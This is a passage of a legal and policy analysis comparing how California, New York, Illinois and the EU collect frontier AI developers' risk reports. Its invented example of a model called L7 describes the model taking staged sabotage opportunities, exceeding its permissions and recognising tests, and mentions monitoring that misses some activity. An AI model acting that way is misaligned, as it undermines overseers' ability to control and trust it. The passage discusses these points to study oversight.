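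Anthropic also published a broader Risk Report in February. According to METR (2026), one section argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the scope of this argument, though not how the company presented its evidence. It pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated the work in full, and that this could be dangerous too. It also recommended improving Anthropic's staff surveys on the use of its models, with a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. If a private summary relies on a survey, a reported speed-up likewise means little unless the reader knows how many people answered and what the company asked them.

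The review of the August report's section on misalignment was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

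Anthropic says in one 2026 report that it mainly redacted information that would make misuse more likely and commercial information whose public benefit did not justify disclosure. Staff who test the company's safety arguments and some outside reviewers can read the redacted passages, and the company asks both groups whether the redactions are appropriate. In the public version of the February Risk Report, Anthropic redacted one entire appendix, including its title.

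The published reports also include embarrassing facts that a summary of test results would leave out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one of them. Anthropic found that contractors had been using its models without bioweapon filters, and that the system had not logged the traffic those filters should have caught. The company then had another model search every human message from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. An accurate assessment of the model's abilities could still miss a failure like this, because the fault was in how the company ran the model.

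A written report also contains only what the company knows. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that evaluators need employee-like access to a company's staff and systems, because documents alone cannot show whether controls work. An evaluator with that access could give Cal OES much better grounds for trusting a summary, but SB 53 does not require developers to grant it.

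### What company frameworks promise

The reports above are voluntary. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, states that the company handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". The policy sets no schedule for submissions to Cal OES and does not list their contents.

Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report includes the company's threat models, test results, safeguards, overall risk rating and reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. At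 least 200 employees receive each report unredacted.

The company could send Cal OES the relevant parts of these reports with little extra work, but they would not necessarily satisfy SB 53, because even a 186-page report could omit an assessment that belongs in the summary. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. As Mowshowitz notes, the August report also leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, whereas the state definition expressly includes them.

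Other companies' frameworks give an official even less information. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies promised only to act "as appropriate" or to consider a step, which makes it hard for a regulator to determine whether they kept their word. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its framework promises.

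A framework could be much more specific. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws partly on SB 53, has a separate heading for internal-use risk reports. It also lists events that trigger a quick evaluation, such as giving a model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it to run significant internal operations. If a company adopted those triggers, Cal OES could work out from its public framework which assessments a summary should mention.

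### An invented example: one model, two summaries

The company, the model and all the figures in this example are fictional. Larkfield, a large frontier developer, has a new model called L7 and files its summaries with Cal OES at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2027 | Larkfield's staff start using L7 | 0 |
| February 20 | Larkfield finishes its assessment of the risks from internal use | 41 |
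| March 31 | Larkfield sends its summary to Cal OES | 80 |
| April 15 | Larkfield releases L7 and publishes a transparency report | 95 |

The state learns about the risk 80 days after internal use began, 39 days after the assessment ended and 15 days before the public does. Larkfield had no finished assessment for the first 41 days of internal use. It could have run a shorter check before giving staff access. Delaney and colleagues mention that Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review first.

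Other rules would change these dates. Under the 14-day limit that Delaney and colleagues propose, counted from the end of the assessment, Cal OES would hear by March 6. If Larkfield had a policy like Anthropic's and concluded on February 20 that L7 was significantly riskier than its earlier models, it would have to publish an analysis by March 22, nine days before the state received its confidential summary.

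If an assessment takes longer, the state could receive the results too late for them to serve as a warning. If Larkfield had finished its assessment on April 2, it could have waited until June 30 to report the results, 76 days after the release.

Larkfield's lawyers might draft the following summary:

> Larkfield assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models during the quarter, in accordance with its published frontier AI framework. The assessment covered the categories of risk in the framework and took account of existing safeguards. Larkfield concluded that the risk is low and that its safeguards are appropriate. It will continue to assess its models and to improve its safeguards where necessary.

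If every sentence is true, this probably meets the words of the law. Its safety team might write this one:

> Since January 10, about 900 Larkfield employees have used L7, an unreleased model, mainly to write code and run AI experiments. L7 can propose changes to Larkfield's training code, but a person must approve each one. Forty employees can use a version without the usual filters. Larkfield finished testing L7 on February 20. L7 completed 61 percent of a set of research tasks, compared with 44 percent for L6, Larkfield's best public model. L7 broke into 9 of 20 simulated company networks, and L6 broke into 4. In a trial with 60 novices, the unfiltered version gave modestly more help than L6 with planning work on a dangerous virus. L7 took 3 of 400 staged opportunities for sabotage. In a separate exercise, monitoring software caught 46 of 50 simulated attempts. The software covered 85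 percent of L7's activity this quarter and will cover all of it by May 1. In ordinary use, L7 exceeded its permissions twice, without causing harm. Larkfield rates the risk of sabotage as low, up from very low last quarter. The best argument against this rating is that L7 sometimes recognised the staged situations as tests. Larkfield did not run a full chemical-weapons trial because L7 did no better than L6 on screening questions. Larkfield plans to release L7 on April 15, with filters. The head of safety will answer questions, and a separate annex covers access controls and staff vetting.

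The lawyers' version leaves out L7, so an official reading it could not tell that a new model exists. Larkfield could send the same four sentences every quarter, whether its models were improving slowly or had just become able to break into most company networks.

The safety team's version compares L7 with the public model and the previous quarter, so an official can see what has changed. The hacking result is the most immediately useful, because the state's cybersecurity centre could use the fifteen days before release to check its own defences and prepare for more capable attackers. The centre would not have time to fix every weak system in California, but it could decide which ones to look at first.

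The summary also gives the official reasons for doubt. The sabotage rating rests partly on staged tests, and L7 recognised some of them, so three attempts in 400 may understate the problem. Monitoring missed 15 percent of the model's activity, but Larkfield has given a date for closing the gap, and Cal OES can check the next summary to see whether it did. Without the summary, the state might never learn that L7 twice exceeded its permissions, because the incidents caused no injury and may not have involved deception.

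On April 15, the official could compare the summary with Larkfield's public transparency report. If the company told the public that L7 was no better at hacking than L6, the private figures would contradict that claim, and Cal OES would have a reason to contact the Attorney General.

The longer version does not reveal the virology procedure, the wording of any successful attack or the activity that monitoring missed. A thief would still learn something from the coverage figure and the number of people with unfiltered access, but Larkfield could move both to the annex. The planned release date and the research score are probably its most commercially sensitive facts.

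Larkfield's lawyers would probably still prefer their own draft, because it contains almost no factual statements that might turn out to be wrong, while the safety team's contains about twenty. An official would also have to take the figures on trust, since Larkfield chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to include.

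## New York and Illinois: the same duty with different rules on sharing

From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers will have to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to New York and Illinois as well as to California. Lawmakers in both states copied the duty almost word for word from California's SB 53, but all three states have different rules on what may happen to a summary after it arrives. New York allows the most sharing, because its regulator may pass a summary to any other government body.

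### New York's regulator

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that lawmakers amend it to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendment, S 8828, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

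The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the main text of the original act. To carry out the law, it creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The state has since named the new office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

Section 1422(2) requires a large frontier developer to send DIGIT a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can request another reasonable schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly describes this as matching California's rule. In California, the developer sets the schedule and tells Cal OES about it. A company that wants to report to New York once a year has to report quarterly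 until DIGIT agrees.

New York's access rule is looser than California's. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict summaries to people with a specific need to know the information, while DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to personnel "authorized to know" it. Under New York's rule, an official may have a manager's permission to read a summary without needing it for their work. New York's act does not specify who gives this permission or require the reader to work for DIGIT, so the office could probably let the department's specialists in bank cybersecurity read a summary about a model's hacking capabilities. That would bring in useful expertise but increase the number of people who could leak the document.

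### Passing summaries on

SB 53 does not mention summaries in its list of documents that Cal OES may share. Section 1422(5) of New York's act explicitly lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. DIGIT may consider factors such as the severity of an incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

The act does not define a governmental entity. The ordinary meaning covers a federal department, a city's police force or a regulator in another state, and perhaps a foreign authority. DIGIT "may consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before it sends anything, but it does not have to. The act also does not require the recipient to promise confidentiality, although DIGIT could ask it to.

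DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports and summaries, "as appropriate", to the office of the Attorney General, who enforces the law. This does not give the Attorney General a right to receive them, because DIGIT could consider the question every quarter and decide against it each time. But the provision gives a DIGIT official who finds a summary thin or suspicious a clear legal basis for sharing it with the office that can sue. An official at Cal OES has to work out whether California law allows that.

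*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using the power on a larger scale. It argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could let states securely share confidential reports on frontier AI. New York would then collect summaries on behalf of states without such a law.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), DLA Piper says that the three laws may together amount to a national standard in practice, partly because anyone, anywhere, can read what developers publish under them. Private summaries don't have this effect by themselves. An official in Ohio wouldn't see them unless New York, or another state with the power to share them, passed them on.

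A secure channel protects a document only in transit. Under section 1422(5), New York's Freedom of Information Law ("article six of the public officers law") does not apply to any report that DIGIT shares, but that law covers only state and local agencies in New York. If DIGIT sent a summary to a regulator in Ohio, a journalist could request it under Ohio's public-records law, and New York's exemption would not bind the Ohio agency. The agency might have other grounds for refusal, such as trade secrets, but they would have to come from Ohio law. DIGIT could reduce the risk of disclosure by checking a recipient's law before sending anything, or by letting the other agency's staff read a summary without keeping a copy.

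### A cross-reference to the wrong section

The copy that stays in New York may also not be exempt from the Freedom of Information Law. Section 1422(6) exempts incident reports submitted "pursuant to this section". It also exempts reports on companies' internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But the duty to send summaries is in section 1422(2). Section 1421 covers frameworks and transparency reports, which developers have to publish anyway.

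The most likely explanation is a copying mistake. California puts the duty to send summaries in its section on transparency and the exemption in the next section, on reporting. New York's drafters moved the duty into the reporting section and apparently forgot to change the reference. S 8828 contains the error, so it is now law and will remain so unless the legislature corrects it.

Suppose a newspaper asks DIGIT for every summary it received in 2027. New York courts read exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law narrowly and expect the agency to justify a refusal. The newspaper could argue that section 1422(6) does not mention documents submitted under section 1422(2). It could add that when the drafters meant section 1422, they wrote "this section", as they did for incident reports in the same sentence.

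DIGIT would have two good answers. First, the exemption would cover almost nothing if read literally, because section 1421 does not require anyone to send the state a confidential report on internal use. Courts try to avoid readings that make a provision pointless, and section 1422(2) directs DIGIT to let developers submit summaries "confidentially". Second, "pursuant to" section 1421 could describe the assessments instead of the report. Section 1421 requires each large developer to have a framework for assessing the risks of internal use, so on that reading a summary of an assessment made under that framework would be exempt.

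DIGIT would probably win, but the second answer would leave a gap in the exemption. Developers must summarise "any" assessment, including one not mentioned in the framework. If a company ran an emergency test after an employee raised an alarm, a summary of the result might not be exempt under that answer.

If DIGIT lost, it could still withhold any parts of the summaries that fall under the Freedom of Information Law's general exceptions. These cover trade secrets, commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. DIGIT would have to justify each redaction, and the newspaper could get the rest. DIGIT would find it hardest to withhold facts that are embarrassing but neither dangerous nor commercially valuable, such as a missed test.

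A copy that DIGIT has forwarded to the Attorney General may be better protected than the original, because the exemption for shared reports in section 1422(5) contains no faulty cross-reference. A requester could point out that this exemption covers only a "report", while earlier sentences distinguish reports from summaries. That argument is weak because section 1422(6) refers to the document as "a report of assessments".

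DIGIT cannot correct the mistake by regulation, because specific exemptions under the Freedom of Information Law must come from a state or federal statute. The legislature could correct it by changing one number. Until then, a careful company will probably mark the sensitive passages of its summaries as trade secrets when it submits them, and it has one more reason to keep the summaries short.

### Rules, registration and penalties

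New York's most useful advantage over California may be section 1429, which lets DIGIT adopt the rules it needs to carry out the act. DIGIT can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Cal OES has no comparable power.

DIGIT could probably require every summary to name the models in use, list the tests and their results, and report how much of the models' activity the company monitored. It could also require a developer that assessed nothing during the quarter to file a short notice, so officials would know whether a missing summary broke the law. A developer might object in court that the legislature asked for a "summary" and left the details to companies. That objection would be much weaker in New York than in California because New York's law refers to additional reporting requirements.

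Section 1428 also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for official questions. It is valid for two years unless the details change or the model is transferred.

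DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have registered, so outsiders will know which companies should be sending summaries in New York. Outsiders in California have to guess, because the state has no such list. New York's list won't show whether the summaries arrived, but DIGIT could disclose that in the annual report it must produce from 2028, which may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

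The duty to pay also gives DIGIT a source of money for specialists, whereas Cal OES depends on the state budget. The act calls for "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify how to calculate them, such as equally or in proportion to each company's revenue.

If the Attorney General sues, a company's first violation can cost it up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. If a developer sent no summaries for a year and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million in New York and $4 million in California. DIGIT itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to register. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million, but Wiley reads the act as also letting the Attorney General seek the larger penalties for a missing disclosure statement.

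The act covers a model only if the company develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. This condition matters more for internal use than for public products, which are available everywhere. If a company trained a model in Texas and only its San Francisco staff used it, the company could argue that the act did not apply until release. The act would probably cover the model if one team used it in a Manhattan office.

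### Is New York ready?

DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on September 21 that the office had appointed its first full-time employee, the deputy director Marc Gilman. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits setting up a reporting system, but DIGIT will also need to hire or borrow people who can judge whether a sabotage test was sound.

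The office has since opened registration, which large developers must complete by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not give a date for the first summaries. If the three months run from the day the law takes effect, they are due around the end of March. DIGIT has until then to decide who is authorised to read them and whether to write rules on their contents. If it waits, companies will settle into their own formats, which will be harder to change later.

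Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the unit will enforce the state's AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy. The unit is the most obvious recipient for any summary that DIGIT finds worrying. James can also learn of problems from technology workers, who can report dangerous or illegal AI development through an online portal that her office publicized in September.

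A proposed stricter law, RAISE Act 2.0, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). DIGIT could use that power to check a summary against the work behind it.

### Illinois

Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, after California and New York, so its legislators could choose between the two states' versions. DLA Piper observes that they generally chose the stricter one. They adopted New York's higher penalties for repeat violations and California's whistleblower protections. However, they followed California on sharing.

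Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on July 6, 2026. Developers must send their summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is similar to Cal OES. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duty to send summaries has no separate start date, so it applies from that day, but developers do not need a frontier AI framework under Illinois law until a year later. This delay should make little difference to what the first summaries contain, because the same companies already have frameworks under California's law.

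The wording on schedules is unclear. A developer must report every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies. It must notify both the Agency and the Attorney General of that schedule in writing, and the sentence ends "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the alternative as a schedule that the Agency has agreed to. *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026), from the law firm Clark Hill, similarly refers to a schedule that the developer submits and the Agency "accepts".

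The grammar supports a different reading, in which the Agency must agree only to the updates. The words "agreed upon" come directly after "written updates, as appropriate", and the developer "specifies" its schedule, while in New York it "requests" one. The firms' reading makes more practical sense, since it is hard to see why an agency would need to agree to receive an update. A developer that wants to report less often would be wise to get the Agency's consent. If the Agency refused and the developer reported less often anyway, a court would have to decide.

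The Attorney General also receives notice of any alternative schedule, and so will know when summaries are due, but the act does not direct the summaries to that office. It requires both the Agency and the Attorney General to restrict reports about internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. This could mean that legislators expected the Attorney General to hold some summaries, or it could equally refer to incident reports, which developers must send to both offices. Either way, the Agency has better grounds than Cal OES for showing a summary to its state's lawyers, because the rule that restricts access also names the Attorney General.

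The act does not expressly allow summaries to be shared beyond those two offices. It lists the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports but, like California's act, not of summaries. New York had already included summaries in its sharing provision, so a court could treat Illinois's omission as deliberate.

Illinois drafted its public-records exemption more carefully than New York did. Section 15(f) covers any report of an assessment of risk from internal use "under subsection (e) of Section 10", which contains the duty to send summaries. Legislators also added a matching entry to the state's Freedom of Information Act. A journalist in Illinois would find it much harder than one in New York to argue that the summaries are public.

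The Agency charges registered developers for the cost of running the system, as New York does, but registration lasts only one year. It has no general rulemaking power, so its authority to require specific contents in a summary is about as doubtful as Cal OES's.

A federal reporting regime might also have a larger effect in Illinois. In New York, a company that follows a recognised federal rule counts as complying only with the state's duty to report incidents. The Illinois provision treats such a company as complying "with this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standards. Morrison Foerster takes this to mean only the corresponding state requirements, so the state's requirements on summaries would still apply unless the federal regime covered summaries too. Illinois may recognise only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

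### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require such audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act. DLA Piper describes Section 10 as the section on frontier AI frameworks, but it also contains the duty to send summaries and the ban on false statements, so the audit should cover those too.

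The audit could provide a check on the summaries that no other part of the three laws provides. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. To check whether a company had summarised "any" assessment, an auditor would need to see a list of the assessments, and could then compare some of them with what the state received. The auditor could notice if the company had left out a test that the model failed.

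The audit still has limits. It tests compliance with the law, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The act prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company may also stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents. Clark Hill describes the requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification of safety practices. That overstates the requirement, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail but does not have to repeat any tests of a model.

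Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also send "a copy of the redacted report" to the Agency and the Attorney General. A second provision lets both offices request access to the report, but again "with redactions". The company makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as for its other published documents. The state therefore receives essentially what anyone can download from the company's website. DLA Piper likewise notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text.

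Strangely, Illinois officials receive confidential summaries of the risks, but the company can redact parts of the auditor's report on whether those summaries were honest. If an auditor found that a company had understated how easily its model evaded monitoring, the company could argue that the details would help an attacker and remove them from the state's copy. It would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as security allowed, so officials might at least know that something was missing.

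State officials might then be able to get the full report, which companies must keep for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The act also exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the Agency or the Attorney General, along with the auditor's working papers. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold these documents sometimes, perhaps because a company had volunteered them or the Attorney General had obtained them in an investigation. An explicit right to inspect the full report on request would have been simpler, and the existing exemption would have kept the report confidential.

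### One summary in three states

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. It also argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. This works best for published documents, which anyone can compare with what a company promised. Whether a private summary has the same effect depends on which officials can read it and what they can do next.

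| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer sets it | DIGIT must agree | Agency may have to agree |
| Permitted readers | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel "authorized to know" | Personnel with a specific need to know |
| Sharing summaries with other bodies | No express power | Any governmental entity | No express power |
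| Attorney General | No stated role | DIGIT must consider sending summaries | Receives notice of an alternative schedule |
| Public-records exemption | Covers summaries | Refers to the wrong section | Covers summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of L7, sends its safety team's detailed summary to all three states on March 31, 2027. The summary gives L7's hacking results and its planned release date, which is fifteen days later. New York's law applies because a few of Larkfield's engineers in Manhattan use the model.

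In California, a few people at Cal OES read the document. They want to warn another state agency but are unsure whether they may share it, so they spend some of the fifteen days asking lawyers. Their counterparts in Illinois are also unsure, but they can consult the Attorney General's staff with more confidence.

In New York, DIGIT can show the summary to the department's bank-security specialists the same day. It can also send copies to the Attorney General's AI unit, a federal cybersecurity agency, and the Attorney General of California, who has no express right to get the summary from Cal OES. California's restrictions apply to the copy Larkfield filed there and don't stop New York from sharing its own.

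Larkfield cannot rely on the caution of two states to limit sharing among officials, because New York may send the same summary anywhere. For now this is only a legal possibility, since New York has not yet received its first summary. If DIGIT shares nothing, only three small groups of officials will read Larkfield's summary.

Public access to the summary depends on the weakest protection that applies to any copy. A journalist needs only one successful request, and would sensibly start in New York, where the exemption has the faulty cross-reference. Each copy that DIGIT sends out of state creates another place to request it. Even a copy in Illinois could be vulnerable, because the exemption there covers reports under the Illinois act. A copy that the Illinois Attorney General received from New York is arguably not such a report, even if it matches the Agency's copy word for word. Similarly,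 a thief needs to breach only the least secure of the three offices or of the bodies to which New York has sent a copy.

Larkfield's lawyers will know all this before they file. They could send a full summary to California and Illinois and a vaguer one to New York, but that would be risky because all three states prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an investigator who obtained both versions would ask why New York's was vaguer. Sending the same cautious text to all three states would be safer, but New York's broad sharing power would then make the summaries less informative in California and Illinois too.

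DIGIT could prevent this by using its rulemaking power to require test results and monitoring figures. Larkfield would then have to produce them for New York and would have little reason to leave them out of the versions for California and Illinois.

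## European Union: what a Model Report contains and when it is due

The EU's Code of Practice lists what a company should tell the AI Office about a powerful model, including how many sample answers to attach from each test. New York's DIGIT could adopt similarly detailed reporting instructions. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories commit to sending the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when they release a covered model in the EU. The state summaries, by contrast, are due on a regular schedule and cover only internal use.

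### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with **systemic risk**. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that use those models. The impact may come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the state definition of catastrophic risk, the Act's definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A large number of small frauds could therefore qualify if only the most advanced models made them possible.

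The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the state threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, either of which may happen before training ends. The provider can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to this class.

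The nine experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urge the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it. Otherwise the AI Office could receive far more long reports than its staff can read carefully.

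### How the Code relates to Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the article's four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not prescribe a format or a date for a risk report. Both come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The seventh of the chapter's ten commitments covers Model Reports.

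The chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the Commission reserves the formal "presumption of conformity" for harmonised technical standards. CSET also describes signatories as enjoying this presumption, which is too strong. Signing does shift the Commission's focus to whether the signatory is keeping its commitments under the Code.

Reports became more important during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators from earlier versions and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

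### What goes into the report

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards", the documents that AI companies publish with new models. However, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code set the contents of a Model Report, while companies decide for themselves what a system card contains.

**Description and behaviour (7.1).** The company gives a "high-level" account of the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, and of how it differs from the company's other models. It also describes how people have used and will use the model, including for developing or overseeing other models, and which versions are available. The company must describe the intended behaviour in more detail, stating the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse.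 It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. The company keeps a detailed description of the design and must give it to the AI Office on request.

**Reasons for proceeding (7.2).** The company must give a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. It must explain its safety margin, which allows for errors. For example, tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, or users may find a way around its safeguards. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and explain who or what influenced the decision to go ahead.

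**Risk analysis and mitigation (7.3).** This is the longest part. Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The fourth risk has no counterpart in the state laws. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes, and describe how they searched.

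For each risk, the company reports an estimate. It also compares the danger when safeguards are in place with what the model can do when testers try to draw out its full capabilities. The company must include "all results" of evaluations relevant to understanding the risk, along with the tasks, the scoring method and, where they exist, human scores for comparison. The estimate can be vague, because the Code accepts a word such as "moderate" in place of a probability.

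The company must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results. Five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. Larkfield's fictional model L7 took 3 of 400 staged opportunities for sabotage, so five randomly chosen runs would have about a 96 percent chance of including none of the three. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the company to add any run that matters to understanding the risk. The AI Office can also ask for a larger sample. An official who read the transcripts could check whether L7 had recognised that it was being tested.

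Under the rest of Measure 7.3, the company describes all its safety and security measures, the limits of the safety measures, and the attackers that its security should withstand. It also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones.

**External reports (7.4).** Signatories must normally involve qualified independent evaluators, explain their choice of evaluator, and attach any reports from these evaluators and from outside security reviews to the Model Report. A Signatory may proceed without an independent evaluator if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Signatories may leave out an external report if an existing confidentiality agreement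 prevents them from sharing it.

**Changes in the risk landscape (7.5).** The last part covers discoveries that matter beyond a single model. The Code's examples include a new way to improve capabilities, a much more efficient design, reasoning that is harder for people to read, and techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites. From these, the AI Office could learn that a method of oversight is about to become less effective. For example, if companies could train powerful models without one large data centre, authorities would have more trouble noticing large training runs. The Code gives examples instead of a fixed list, so companies have more discretion than under Measure 7.3.

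Even with this much detail, two reports may be hard to compare. Each company defines its own risk levels and decides which ones are acceptable, as *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out. The paper also argues that choices such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The claim about disclosure goes slightly too far for signatories, because Measure 7.2 requires an account of the decision to proceed, and the Code has companies keep track of their "key decisions" on risk for the AI Office to request.

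### When the report is due

The AI Office receives several documents over a model's life.

| Event | Document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company reaches the computing threshold or learns that it will | Notification | Two weeks |
| The company approves its safety framework or an update | Unredacted framework | Five business days |
| Release in the EU | Model Report | By the time of release |
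| Release, if the company uses the permitted delay | Interim report, then the full Model Report | Interim report "without delay"; full report up to 15 business days late |
| The company has reason to think that its justification no longer holds | Updated Model Report | A "reasonable" time to finish, then five business days |
| Six months since the last report on one of the company's most capable released models | Updated Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |

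A company may use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the material under Measures 7.2 and 7.5, so it gives the company's reasons for release but not the test results behind them. The public could therefore use a model for about three weeks before the AI Office saw the evidence that the model was safe enough.

Larkfield would report to the EU later than to California, which receives its summary 15 days before L7's release. The Model Report is due on the release date, April 15, 2027, or in early May with the delay. But the AI Office would probably have known about L7 for months, because any frontier model under state law is also above the EU threshold, and the notification duty can apply while a model is still in training.

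A Model Report must cover internal use, but internal use alone does not require a company to submit one. If a company never releases a model in the EU, the Code sets no date for a Model Report on it. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, could be the subject of a summary in California but appear in the EU only in the part of another model's report that looks ahead to more advanced systems. The Commission considers that the duty to assess systemic risk begins with the main training run, so a company should have evidence by then, but the Code does not require the company to submit it before release.

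After release, a company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and evidence that earlier tests were unreliable. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved only a similar model, so one company's accident could oblige a competitor to revise its report. If the company plans a change that would undermine the justification, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version.

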